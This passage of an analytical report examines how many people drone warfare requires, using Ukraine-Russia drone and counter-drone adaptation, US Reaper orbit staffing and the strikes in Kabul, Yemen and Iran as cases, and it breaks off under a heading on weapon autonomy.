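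Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering* also argues that robots appeal to Ukraine because they reduce losses, even though they don't reduce the number of posts. Over a year of war, lower losses mean fewer soldiers to replace, which matters to an army that struggles to find recruits. This would matter much less in a quiet occupation, where few soldiers carrying supplies would die and the robots would still need operators.

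Moving people to other jobs also helps if more people can do the new jobs. One operator Frontliner interviewed is 54 and trained for only a few days. Witcher employs a machine gunner with gout and is looking for veterans and people with health problems. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robot school had trained 507 people, most of them civilians, when the Odessa Journal reported on it. Few of these people could carry 50 kilograms through a kill zone. Ukraine still uses about as many people as before for some of this work, but it can choose them from more of the population.

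### More drone troops in armies of the same size

Russia is moving people into drone units quickly. Brovdi estimates that it had 86,000 drone troops at New Year 2026, 100,000 on 1 April and 114,000 in early May, and plans to have 168,000 by the end of the year (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026, *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops*). He concedes that some of the figures may be inflated. The target may also be partly a projection from recent growth, which averaged about 7,000 people a month between New Year and early May and would produce almost exactly that total if it continued.

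Russia's total force in Ukraine has barely changed. Vladimir Putin put it at nearly 700,000 in June 2024 and just over 700,000 in June 2026, according to The Insider's *Russia reports recruiting 1.9 million troops since 2023* (2026). Ukrainian military intelligence counted 670,000 in August, plus 65,000 in reserve. If all the drone troops serve in Ukraine, their share of the force rose from 12 to 16 percent in four months and would reach 24 percent if they numbered 168,000. Some probably serve elsewhere, so the actual shares are probably smaller. Russia doesn't seem to be planning for a smaller army. Oleksandr Syrskyi said in March that it wanted to enlarge its force in Ukraine to 800,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia wants to expand its occupying forces to 800,000* (2026).

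Ukraine's army has shrunk from 880,000 personnel in January 2025 (Euromaidan Press' *Zelenskyy*) to 800,000, which President Zelenskyy later called its real size (Ukrinform's *Size of AFU under possible agreement can be 800,000 personnel*). The drop is poor evidence that Ukraine needs fewer soldiers, because the army is short of them.

Army sizes alone can't show whether drones reduce the number of people needed, because a government fighting for territory sends as many soldiers as it can recruit and uses any that drones free up for more fighting. Any saving would show up as better results with the same number of people. Ukraine got better results in early 2026, but Russia got worse ones while adding tens of thousands of drone troops.

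One side's drones also increase the number of people the other side needs. Russian authorities report recruiting about 1.87 million contract soldiers and volunteers since the beginning of 2023, yet the force in Ukraine is no larger than it was two years ago. Some recruits may be counted twice, and not all go to Ukraine, but much of this recruitment must have replaced losses. It's hard to see how drones have reduced the total number of people the two armies lose.

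Ukraine's pay scales are further evidence that infantry are still scarce. Wilk reports that infantry can earn up to 460,000 hryvnias a month, about $10,000, under the reform announced in June 2026. The notice for an FPV navigator offers 50,000 to 120,000. Part of the difference pays for danger, but an army that had replaced its infantry wouldn't need to offer so much to recruit more. Ukraine also wants foreigners to fill 30 to 50 percent of infantry and assault posts, which Wilk estimates would take 60,000 to 100,000 people.

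Drones do influence where those people go. In Militarnyi's *Personnel Losses Fallen by 25% Since July* (2026), Mykhailo Drapatyi, who has replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, says that since July the army has allocated reinforcements after considering how active and dense each unit's positions are and which unmanned systems its infantry use. He says this is one reason Ukrainian losses have fallen by 25 percent, along with better commanders and protection.

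### Does automation raise the demand for judgement?

In their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer a general explanation for why armies with more machines don't shrink. They argue that AI makes it easier to predict things, such as whether a shape in a video is a tank. When one input becomes easier to get, the things people use with it become more valuable. For prediction, those are good data and human judgement about what matters, such as whether hitting that tank is worth revealing the crew's position. Both are scarce in war, and the enemy attacks both. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex and to rely more on people.

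Both armies have become more complex. Russia created a separate drone branch in 2025, and an analyst cited in Militarnyi's *Russia Establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) has identified eight brigades with known chains of command and separate regiments for its field armies. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service expects Russia to have about 190 drone battalions. Ukraine is forming its second new drone brigade of 2026 (Stanovych, *Second drone brigade in two months*, 2026).

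The gap between 3 and 15.2 hits a month supports Lindsay's argument more directly, if organisation and skill explain much of it. So does the make-up of the FPV crew, in which the navigator needs the most experience and the pilot can be a tactical novice. Some evidence on organisation points the other way, though. Bidochko reports that officers in Ukraine's Third Army Corps told interviewers that ground robots had reduced paperwork and let junior officers coordinate units without waiting for approval from above. Coordinating units this way still takes judgement, but it needs fewer layers of command.

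The growth in drone troops gives Lindsay's argument less support than it appears to, because most of these machines have little automation. An FPV pilot steers by hand, a relay pilot changes batteries and a robot operator watches a road for hours. Armies need these people because software can't yet do their work. Lindsay's argument is about the people armies would still need if it could, and the totals for drone troops don't count those people separately.

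## How much human work does it take to keep drones effective against an adapting enemy?

A drone that hits its targets this month may fail next month because the enemy has retuned its jammers. Keeping drones effective therefore requires support staff, such as engineers who change the radios and instructors who retrain the pilots. The number an army needs depends on how often the enemy adapts and how much work each response takes.

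### From radio links to glass fibre

Soldiers in Ukraine began using drones for reconnaissance in 2014 and were dropping explosives from them by 2015, according to *Game of drones*, published by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw. Many of the drones were commercial models. Even in 2024, Ukraine imported almost 600,000 light drones from China, mostly small multi-rotor aircraft with a built-in camera.

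These drones depend on a radio link, which a jammer can drown out by transmitting on the same frequencies as the pilot. Russia put thousands of jammers along the front, and OSW cites an estimate that jamming neutralised up to 75 percent of both sides' drones in 2024. If only one drone in four gets through, a crew has to launch four on average to get one to the target, so jamming can quadruple the work behind each hit.

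OSW reports that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, but also that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. If jammers really stopped three quarters of all drones, the 70 percent can't be a share of all launches, and it may cover only drones that kept their signal. The failure rate is more useful for estimating labour, because it implies that a crew uses on average 2.5 to 5 FPV drones for each target it destroys.

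The simplest answer to jamming is to move to a frequency the jammer doesn't cover. The enemy then finds the new frequency and adjusts its jammers. A Russian commander called Ishtuganov, quoted by the US broadcaster KEYT, says his side reconfigures its jammers when the Ukrainians change frequencies, and changes its own frequencies when the Ukrainians jam them.

Fibre-optic drones avoid this contest because they have no radio link to jam. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, which carries the pilot's commands and a sharp video picture. Ukraine had early models in 2023 but dropped them in favour of AI guidance. Russia first used them in the summer of 2024 and deployed them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian units received their first ones that April. The cable and its spool make the drone more expensive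 and less agile, and reduce the explosives it can carry.

Terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight, also gets around jamming, but it often makes the drone less effective. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a study for the British think tank RUSI, cites a Ukrainian drone officer who says that his pilots would use terminal guidance only against certain kinds of target if they could keep their video feed. It works best on objects with a regular outline, such as antennas and other drones.

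Nets stop a drone however it is controlled, but people have to hang and repair them. Russian FPV drones first reached the edge of Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city, in autumn 2025, and by the following summer they were flying well into it. The authorities hung nets along the ring road and, from autumn 2026, inside the city. *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* (Kulish, 2026) shows municipal workers mending a net that snow had damaged. On 1 December a fibre-optic drone still reached the city centre. An air defence officer told Kulish that Ukrainian jammers also couldn't reliably stop Russian drones on new radio frequencies.

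### Interceptors against jets

The best before-and-after figures come from the defence of Ukrainian cities against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches by the thousand. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $30,000, while the Western missiles that can shoot it down cost from $450,000 to about $3.7 million each, according to Kasapoğlu in *Ukraine’s Drone War*. Ukraine therefore relied partly on mobile teams with heavy machine guns. Russia responded by flying the drones higher, where they were harder to hit.

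Ukraine next turned to interceptor drones, small, fast aircraft that pilots steer into Shaheds. By February 2026, interceptor crews accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). They flew 55 percent more missions in March than in February. Russian launches fell after a peak in May, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) interprets the decline as a Ukrainian success.

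Then Russia switched to jet-powered Shaheds. These reach 600 kilometres per hour, more than three times the speed of the propeller version, according to *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026). Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. By the end of August, Ukraine had tested four possible interceptors against them but was still looking for an effective defence.

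| Period, 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Number getting through per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | about 290 |
| October | about 4,000 | about 67% | about 300 |
| One week in late November | about 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

The September figures are President Zelenskyy's, reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). The October row combines the 2,688 interceptions reported in *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) with the report in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) that a third got through. The last row is calculated from the count of 255 in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). All the figures are based on Ukrainian official reports, and a single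 week may not be typical.

Between September and late November, the share of Russian jet drones that got through Ukraine's defenses fell from 45 to 23 percent. But Russia launched so many more that the number getting through each week fell by only about a tenth, even though Ukraine's defenders were shooting down more than twice as many per week.

Shooting down jet drones also depended heavily on the expensive defences that interceptor drones were meant to save Ukraine from using. Fenbert reports that F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones shot down, and that Ukraine has trouble getting enough missiles for the F-16s. Ukraine now stops 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather, but it still needs the crews who do this because Russia can send both kinds of drone.

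### How long a method lasts

Some advantages disappear within days. When Ryan visited Ukraine for CSIS in October 2025, Ukrainians told him that a new technique for getting long-range drones through Russian air defences could be out of date a week or two after it worked. Russian units move constantly, so Ukrainian planners and their NATO supporters keep revising their picture of the whole air defence system. The Kyiv Independent's *Deadly, elite, and scaling* reports that a deputy commander at the front, callsign Komers, saw the opposing drone unit's tactics change completely in two or three days. He later put this down to the arrival of an elite Russian unit.

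Countering a new weapon takes longer than changing a route or a frequency. Those changes mainly require information, whereas a new interceptor also needs a production line and pilots who can fly it. Ukraine delivered its first fibre-optic drones to units about nine months after Russia introduced them. After jet drones surged in July, Ukraine took about four months to start stopping three quarters of them.

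Ukraine had to keep attacking Russian air defences with drones to keep its advantage over them. Its drone pilots destroyed about 20 Russian radars of one type over several months, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026). Russia brought in replacements, placed jammers nearby and attacked the drones' launch sites, but the pilots knocked out the new radars too.

### Who does the adapting

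Russia's defence ministry set up the Rubicon centre in August 2024 to develop drones, train crews and fight with its own units. By spring 2026 it had about 5,000 people, up from 1,450 a year earlier, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026). About 175 worked at headquarters, 270 in seven departments that include research and development, and 700 in training and support. That leaves about 3,850, or roughly three-quarters, in combat units.

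Many people in the combat units don't fly attack drones either. A standard detachment has 474 posts, 245 of them in its strike groups. Another 35 people do reconnaissance, and 29 run the radars, jammers and radio receivers it uses against enemy drones. Most of the others handle command, communications, ammunition, repairs, supplies and evacuation. Rubicon does research for the whole Russian military, so an ordinary drone unit probably has a smaller share of engineers. But these totals leave out everyone who works on new designs at the manufacturers.

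Ukraine spreads the work more widely. Many small teams assemble drones in home workshops and can tailor them to a particular unit. As a result, the Unmanned Systems Forces use more than 250 models with different parts and procedures, which makes more work for the engineers who prepare drones for the crews. Some units also do their own research. Group 12, an interceptor unit, has analytical and research divisions, and Militarnyi interviewed their heads in *Ukraine’s Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones*.

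Russia saves some of this labour by using standard drone models, which CSIS lists among the reasons for Russia's slight lead in 2025. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia’s Drone Centralization* (2026) argues that a centralised system can mobilise resources quickly but struggles to keep innovating. Ukraine's better results in 2026 fit that argument, though after its success against ordinary Shaheds it was slow to respond to the jet-powered ones.

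Jamming needs specialists because it also disrupts the jammer's own side. Watling found that units may have to coordinate frequencies down to platoon level, and that attacks can fail when they don't. Before an assault, someone has to decide when and on which frequencies to jam, and which Ukrainian drones to keep on the ground.

Interceptor crews show how long it can take to get results from new equipment. In 2025 many crews had no interceptors to launch during Russian attacks. By March 2026 production had largely solved this, according to Group 12. Yet Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Air Force reports efficiency problems* describes uneven results in an Air Force review of its more than 300 interceptor crews. Over the year, 66 crews had each shot down more than ten Shaheds and 170 had shot down none, so about a fifth of the crews made most of the interceptions.

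The Air Force replied that many of the crews were new, still in training and short of equipment (Romanenko, *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception*, 2026). That is a fair defence, but it also means that many people were being paid before they contributed anything. Crews are also hard to keep. *There are no good hands anymore* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that some trainees didn't want to finish an air defence course because they feared that other units would poach them or that commanders would send them to the front.

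Even experienced crews have to retrain when the target changes. *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that an interceptor's pilot can barely tell it apart from a jet drone flying at the same speed. Ukraine is building simulators to prepare pilots for the 900 km/h drones it expects Russia to use next.

### Hunting the pilots

In Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025), a Ukrainian operator explains why drone crews are valuable targets: "It's easy to replace a drone, but it's hard to replace a drone pilot." Rubicon, the Russian unit, specialises in hunting pilots. According to the British military outlet Forces News, its crews locate Ukrainian operators by intercepting their signals. They also attack the antennas and satellite terminals the operators depend on. Rubicon published videos of 31 strikes in January 2025 and 2,246 in November. The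 videos are propaganda, and the count covers all kinds of targets, but an increase that large almost certainly reflects more attacks as well as more publicity.

Fibre-optic control gives pilots some protection because it doesn't broadcast a signal, but Watling reports that the Russians can still find and strike them. Reconnaissance teams are especially exposed because their equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes and they can't move it quickly.

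The attacks create more work for Ukraine even when they kill nobody. Pilots have moved further back, which shortens their reach beyond the front line, and most FPV kills now occur within 3 kilometres of the forward Ukrainian positions. People have to dig bunkers for crews and headquarters, and commanders have to place air defences and jammers near their drone teams. In early 2026, Ukrainian sources cited by the Institute for the Study of War described fibre-optic drones that sat beside supply roads and took off when a target approached, which made it more dangerous to bring crews food and batteries.

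Ukraine responded by attacking Rubicon, the Russian unit that hunts its drone pilots. In *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026), Third Army Corps commander Andrii Biletskyi says his corps used drones "without limit" against every Rubicon position it found during Operation Vivaldi. He claims that Rubicon's morale fell sharply. Russia has also assigned Rubicon to protect occupied areas from Ukrainian medium-range drones. Another brigade, which Russia wants to expand from 1,300 people to 7,000, will help defend the neighbouring Russian regions.

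Both armies partly staffed their elite drone units by taking crews from ordinary brigades. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says this weakened Ukrainian brigades, at least for a time, and expects the same in Russia. Rubicon's growth from 1,450 to 5,000 people therefore overstates how many people Russia added to the drone war. It still shows how many Russia was willing to assign to a force that spends much of its effort targeting Ukrainian drone crews.

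### Could AI do the adapting?

Responding to a countermeasure means noticing what has changed, working out an answer, fitting it to thousands of machines, testing them and training people to use them. AI systems already write software and analyse large amounts of data in other fields, so they could plausibly take over much of the analysis and design, but people still have to do physical repairs such as mending a net or replacing a radio on a muddy drone.

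Both armies use AI, though the public evidence is mainly about its use in weapons and command systems. Rubicon has development groups for computer vision, artificial intelligence and reverse engineering. Kasapoğlu describes Ukrainian networks in which AI helps combine data from sensors and weapons, and argues that Ukraine's combat records are uniquely valuable for training such systems. Such software can help Ukraine notice new Russian tactics sooner. The evidence that AI is designing the countermeasures is much weaker.

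Even fully automating design might save few people directly. If software replaced all 270 people in Rubicon's departments, the centre would shrink by about 5 percent. The indirect effect could be larger, because a better design can make every crew more productive. But if AI produced new designs faster, the people who fit and test them could have more work.

A shortage of ideas didn't hold Ukraine back in two of the most important rounds, either. It had fibre-optic drones in 2023 but chose to develop something else. Ryan was already describing jet-powered Shaheds in autumn 2025, more than half a year before Russia used them on a large scale, and Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for not preparing. An AI system might have given those leaders better advice, but they would still have had to act on it and build the interceptors in time.

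Automation could save the most labour in retraining. The Air Force has to train each interceptor pilot separately, but it could copy improved guidance software to every interceptor. Interceptors are also a promising place to start because terminal guidance works well on targets with a regular outline, such as drones, and jet-powered drones are becoming too fast for human pilots to follow easily. People would still have to move, launch and repair the interceptors, but they wouldn't have to relearn how to fly them each time Russia built a faster drone.

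Adaptation may not always need as many people as it does in the war in Ukraine. Much of the work there exists because machines can't yet do physical repairs, and because each side faces an enemy with factories, engineers and access to Chinese parts. An occupier whose opponents had lost their industry would probably face fewer new weapons and need fewer people to keep up with them. It would still face some, since Ukrainians have built useful attack drones from imported parts in workshops at home.

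## How many people are behind a remote drone campaign with no troops on the ground?

Ukraine's FPV crews work within reach of Russian weapons, but most of the people who operate the United States' much larger drones are thousands of kilometres from the target. The Predator, which the US Air Force retired in 2018, and its successor, the Reaper, can watch a place for most of a day and then fire a missile at it, with no American soldier in the country below. These campaigns put very few Americans in danger, but they need more than a few people to run them.

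### One place in the sky

The Air Force plans this work in orbits, places in the sky where large drones take turns keeping watch around the clock. Each orbit usually takes four aircraft, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* (2021), by the defence analyst Todd Harrison.

Traditionally, a crew at an airfield near the war zone launches and lands the drone over a direct radio link, because a satellite signal takes about half a second to reach the aircraft and return, which is too slow for landing by hand. After launch, the local crew hands the drone over to a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras, at a base in the United States. These remote crews work in shifts and send the video to analysts at other sites. When fuel runs low, another drone takes over and the first flies back to the local crew. Keeping one drone on station therefore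 requires at least two pilots and two sensor operators on duty at any moment.

The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the jobs behind an orbit.

| Job | People per orbit |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Video crew | 30 |
| Signals intelligence | 12 |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Leadership | 39 |
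| Total | 212 |

Only about one in eight of these people flies the drone or points its cameras.

The Air Force's own counts are somewhat lower. In early 2010 its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, told Congress that an orbit took around 170 operators, maintainers and analysts, up from the 140 he had given that February (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*). Creech Air Force Base's *Top 10 RPA myths busted* puts the number at nearly 200 and calls it a myth that these aircraft need less manpower. Harrison counts only 108, but he leaves out the analysts, who can make up most of the staff when a drone collects more imagery. The high-flying Global Hawk took about 260 people per orbit, 160 of whom analysed images (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*).

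The Air Force flew 33 orbits in 2008 and 60 in 2015, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors. Sixty orbits take 10,200 people at Schwartz's figure of 170 per orbit, or about 12,700 at 212 per orbit. Neither total includes instructors or the people who build the drones.

Harrison found that drones needed fewer personnel per flying hour than crewed surveillance aircraft, and the same video would need as many analysts whichever aircraft filmed it. (The Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, helped fund his study, but his figures come from Air Force data.) Drones therefore reduced the labour needed for each hour of surveillance, but the total still grew because commanders kept asking for more hours. In the 2017 fiscal year, Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined.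 Harrison concludes that the drone units added to the crewed ones rather than replacing them.

### Too few people for unmanned aircraft

By 2016 the Air Force had 1,300 drone pilots, more than it had for any other type of aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even so, it had just cut its orbits from 65 to 60 because it couldn't staff them all.

General Mark Welsh, Schwartz's successor, said in 2015 that drone crews had worked 12-hour days for years, with six days on and two off. During surges the Air Force flew ten more orbits than it had people for, and crews worked seven days in a row. So many experienced people were flying missions that too few were left to teach. The Air Force trained 180 new drone pilots a year and lost 240, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force filled the gap with pilots on loan from crewed aircraft, who held 37 percent of the drone pilot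 posts in March 2016, an earlier GAO report found.

In September 2019 the Air Force was still short of drone crews, with 1,320 pilots for 1,652 posts and 919 sensor operators for 1,277. GAO held 14 group discussions with crews at three bases. In 12 of them, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep, and they described shifts that changed every five to eight weeks. These groups don't represent the whole force, but earlier studies had found the same problems.

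The Air Force increased its number of drone pilots by 45 percent from August 2015, but the number of posts grew by 41 percent, so the gap barely closed. Some of the new posts were meant to give exhausted units time away from combat to train and rest. The crew numbers of the early 2010s were therefore too low for a campaign lasting years, because they depended on a pace that people couldn't keep up.

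### What automation has changed

The clearest change is that Reapers can now take off and land automatically, supervised by a distant crew that controls them by satellite. Nieberg (2026), in *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base*, reports that this has reduced the number of airmen needed and lets Reaper units concentrate on surveillance and strikes.

Past deployments took about 55 maintainers, but an exercise in North Dakota used ten, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*. In a trial in Poland, eight people did work that had taken 30 to 150 (Gocso, in *USAFE-AFAFRICA demonstrates breakthrough mobile MQ-9A satellite launch, recovery package*). If ten maintainers were enough for a permanent orbit and the local flight crews went home, the 212 would fall by 53, or a quarter.

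That is probably too optimistic. The North Dakota team looked after two Reapers for ten days and borrowed towing tractors and other equipment from the host base. A real orbit requires maintaining four aircraft for months, including the heavier repairs. The saving in local flight crews is more certain, at about eight people per orbit, or 480 for 60 orbits, but Nieberg's account suggests that the Air Force is using such people to fly more missions.

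The next step is to raise the fan-out, the number of machines one person can control at once. In late 2023 a single crew controlled three Reapers from one workstation, which an Air Force colonel called important for reducing manpower (The Aviationist's *U.S. AFSOC Demonstrates Simultaneous Control Of Three MQ-9A RPAs* (2024)). The crew did this for about 30 minutes, according to SOFX. If crews could do it all day, the number of pilots and sensor operators flying each orbit from home could fall from 20 to about seven. That would save only about 13 of the 212 people behind each orbit, because most of them don't fly the drone.

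Software that analyzes video could save more manpower, since 30 people per orbit do that work. But Michael Donley, a former Air Force secretary, said the drones collected data at rates that "vastly exceed what our analysts can fully exploit", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* gives this as one reason for capping the fleet at 65 orbits. An air force with that backlog would probably use better software to get through more video before cutting any analysts.

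Even if all three kinds of automation worked as well as possible and the Air Force used every saving to cut staff, an orbit would need about 116 people, mostly maintainers, managers and intelligence staff.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The US government planned to rely on strikes from bases outside Afghanistan, known as over-the-horizon strikes, after its troops left the country in August 2021. The day before the last troops flew out of Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed ten civilians in the city.

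Drones had followed a man in a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours (The Intercept, 2021). The cameras showed where he drove and stopped, but the operators had to infer who he was and what he carried. They wrongly believed that the car held Islamic State fighters and explosives (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group represented by the ACLU. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Video from two minutes before the launch shows a child in the compound, but CBS News reports that nobody noticed the child at the time.

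The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found no crime in the Kabul drone strike. After an investigation that included interviews with 29 people, he blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication (Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021)). He called the failure "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021)). He also noted that he had weeks to study the data, while the strike team had hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*).

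A shortage of people watching the screens doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Better software might have spotted the child, but no analysis of the video was likely to show that Ahmadi worked for an aid group. A neighbour or colleague could have said so, and warned that children lived at the house. But informants lie and make mistakes, so an army needs people to recruit them and check what they say, which is much harder to do from another country.

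Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this "very unique" one, which took place under time pressure and the threat of an attack. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike calls the drone programme's basic methods into question. Said is right that the time pressure was unusual, but over-the-horizon strikes generally have less local knowledge to draw on, and watching the same video for longer only partly makes up for that.

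### Yemen, 2025

The Houthis, an armed group that governs much of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in 2023. On 15 March 2025 the United States began Operation Rough Rider, a bombing campaign to stop them. According to *What the End of the Houthi Campaign Means for U.S. Power* (Knights, 2025), the campaign lasted 52 days and consisted of more than a thousand airstrikes in seventy waves.

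Crewed aircraft and warships played a large part, so the drone crews were only some of the people involved. The United States sent two carrier strike groups to the Red Sea area that year (Bilmes, 2025). An American aircraft carrier has roughly 5,000 people on board, including its air wing, so the two carriers account for about 10,000 people, not counting their escorts, land bases or drone units.

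The Houthis shot down seven Reapers, together worth $200 million, in March and April. Members of Congress estimated that the operation cost $1 billion (DefenseScoop, 2025). Bilmes estimates that American operations against the Houthis and elsewhere in the region, excluding Iran, cost $2.76 billion to $4.95 billion over the whole fiscal year.

The campaign ended with an Omani-brokered deal that Knights calls fragile. The Houthis would stop attacking American military ships, aircraft and drones, and the United States would stop bombing. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper told the Senate in June that the Houthis had not fired at American forces for 40 days and that "we have freedom of navigation today" (Janes). JINSA, an American think tank, says the strikes killed leaders and destroyed stockpiles, but the Sana'a Center's *Houthis Remain Resilient As US Terminates Air Campaign* concludes that the events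 of that spring emboldened the group.

These accounts are compatible because they describe different outcomes. The bombing hurt the Houthis and made American forces safer. But the agreement, as Knights describes it, didn't protect other countries' merchant ships, and the Houthis still governed the capital, Sanaa. There was talk of a ground offensive by their Yemeni opponents, but it never happened.

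### Iran, 2026

Reapers did much more of the fighting in the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran that ended in early May 2026. According to FPRI (2026), they found and watched air defences, then struck them or passed their location to another weapon. A retired general who had commanded Reaper units told Nieberg that the drones had found dozens, perhaps hundreds, of mobile launchers. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, testified that no other aircraft came close to the Reaper's number of strikes on Iran (MiGFlug's *America Just Lost a Quarter of Its Reapers*).

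The United States lost 45 Reapers, a quarter of its stockpile, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. Iran shot down most of them with missiles, though some crashed after losing contact with their operators (Defence24). At the average value of the Reapers lost over Yemen, the 45 were worth about $1.3 billion. If each had carried two people, 90 would have gone down, but the crews were flying them remotely and all remained available for the next shift.

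The Air Force had too few people to operate its drones in the 2010s, but after heavy losses in Iran it could run short of drones instead. General Atomics had fewer than ten new or company-owned Reapers of the same model to offer (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief*). The Air Force has since sped up work on a cheaper replacement, with a planned airframe price of $10 million before sensors (Novelly (2026), in *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*).

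### Who held the ground?

Drones can deny an enemy the use of ground to a limited extent. Iranian and Houthi crews risked losing a missile launcher if they drove it into the open. But drones can't search a house, run a checkpoint or protect a witness, and none of these campaigns gave the United States control over the people on the ground.

The comparison with an occupation therefore depends on what the people are needed to do. The roughly 12,000 people behind 60 orbits could instead provide 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants for a population of 600,000, without allowing for rotation. As drone staff they can watch 60 places in several countries at once, which no garrison of that size could do, but they can't govern any of them. A remote campaign seems to save manpower compared with an invasion in large part because no occupation follows.

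Where American air power did help change who held territory, other forces held the ground. Predators and Reapers carried out more than 1,800 strikes in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between August 2014 and June 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but Iraqi troops and Kurdish-led Syrian fighters took the towns and stayed in them. An Air Force count of people per orbit does not include those troops and fighters.

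## How autonomous are the weapons now in use?

Cutting the number of people behind a drone usually means giving some of their work to software. People can easily overestimate how much software already does, because "unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. When Ukraine announced in April 2026 that robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, The Decoder (2026) pointed out that the robots weren't necessarily autonomous.

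### Seven steps of an attack

An attack involves launching a weapon, navigating to the target area, searching it, identifying what is there, deciding whether to attack, striking, and assessing the result. The table shows who does each step for five weapons.

| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Shahed-type drone | Harpy | V2U, as Ukrainian intelligence describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
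| Launch | crew | crew | crew | crew | crew |
| Navigate | pilot | pilot, sometimes with software | software, on a preset route | software | software |
| Search | crew and reconnaissance team | crew and reconnaissance team | no search, because the target is a fixed place | software | software |
| Identify | crew | crew, sometimes with software | planners, before launch | software | software |
| Decide | crew | crew | planners, before launch | software | software |
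| Strike | pilot | software | software | software | software |
| Assess | people watching through another drone | people watching through another drone | analysts | analysts | analysts or another drone's crew |

People launch all five weapons and find out afterwards what the weapons hit. The decision to attack matters most in law but may take only seconds. Crews spend most of their time flying to the target and searching for it, so software that makes only the decision saves very little labour.

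CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI saves the most labour in intelligence, where it replaces 99 percent of the human work of analysing sound and text. AI also helps Ukrainian forces track targets and navigate, but these systems don't typically find, select and attack a target on their own.

### In, on and out of the loop

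A person is "in the loop" if the weapon can't attack until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person is "on the loop" if they supervise a weapon that chooses its own targets and they can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene after launch.

American policy uses different terms. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets" on its own once someone has switched it on. If an operator can step in and stop the attack, the weapon is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A "semi-autonomous" weapon attacks only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected.

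These definitions classify a weapon by whether a person selects its target. An FPV drone that chases a truck without help is semi-autonomous if a pilot selected the truck. So is a Shahed that flies hundreds of kilometres to coordinates that a planner entered. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

That rule can be hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it's unclear whether the swarm is allowed to hunt for them one by one.

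None of these categories measures how much labour a weapon needs. An operator who watches a single drone all day in case it makes a mistake is on the loop, even though the army needs as many people as before. A landmine attacks whoever steps on it without anyone watching, but the directive excludes mines.

### Makers' claims and documented use

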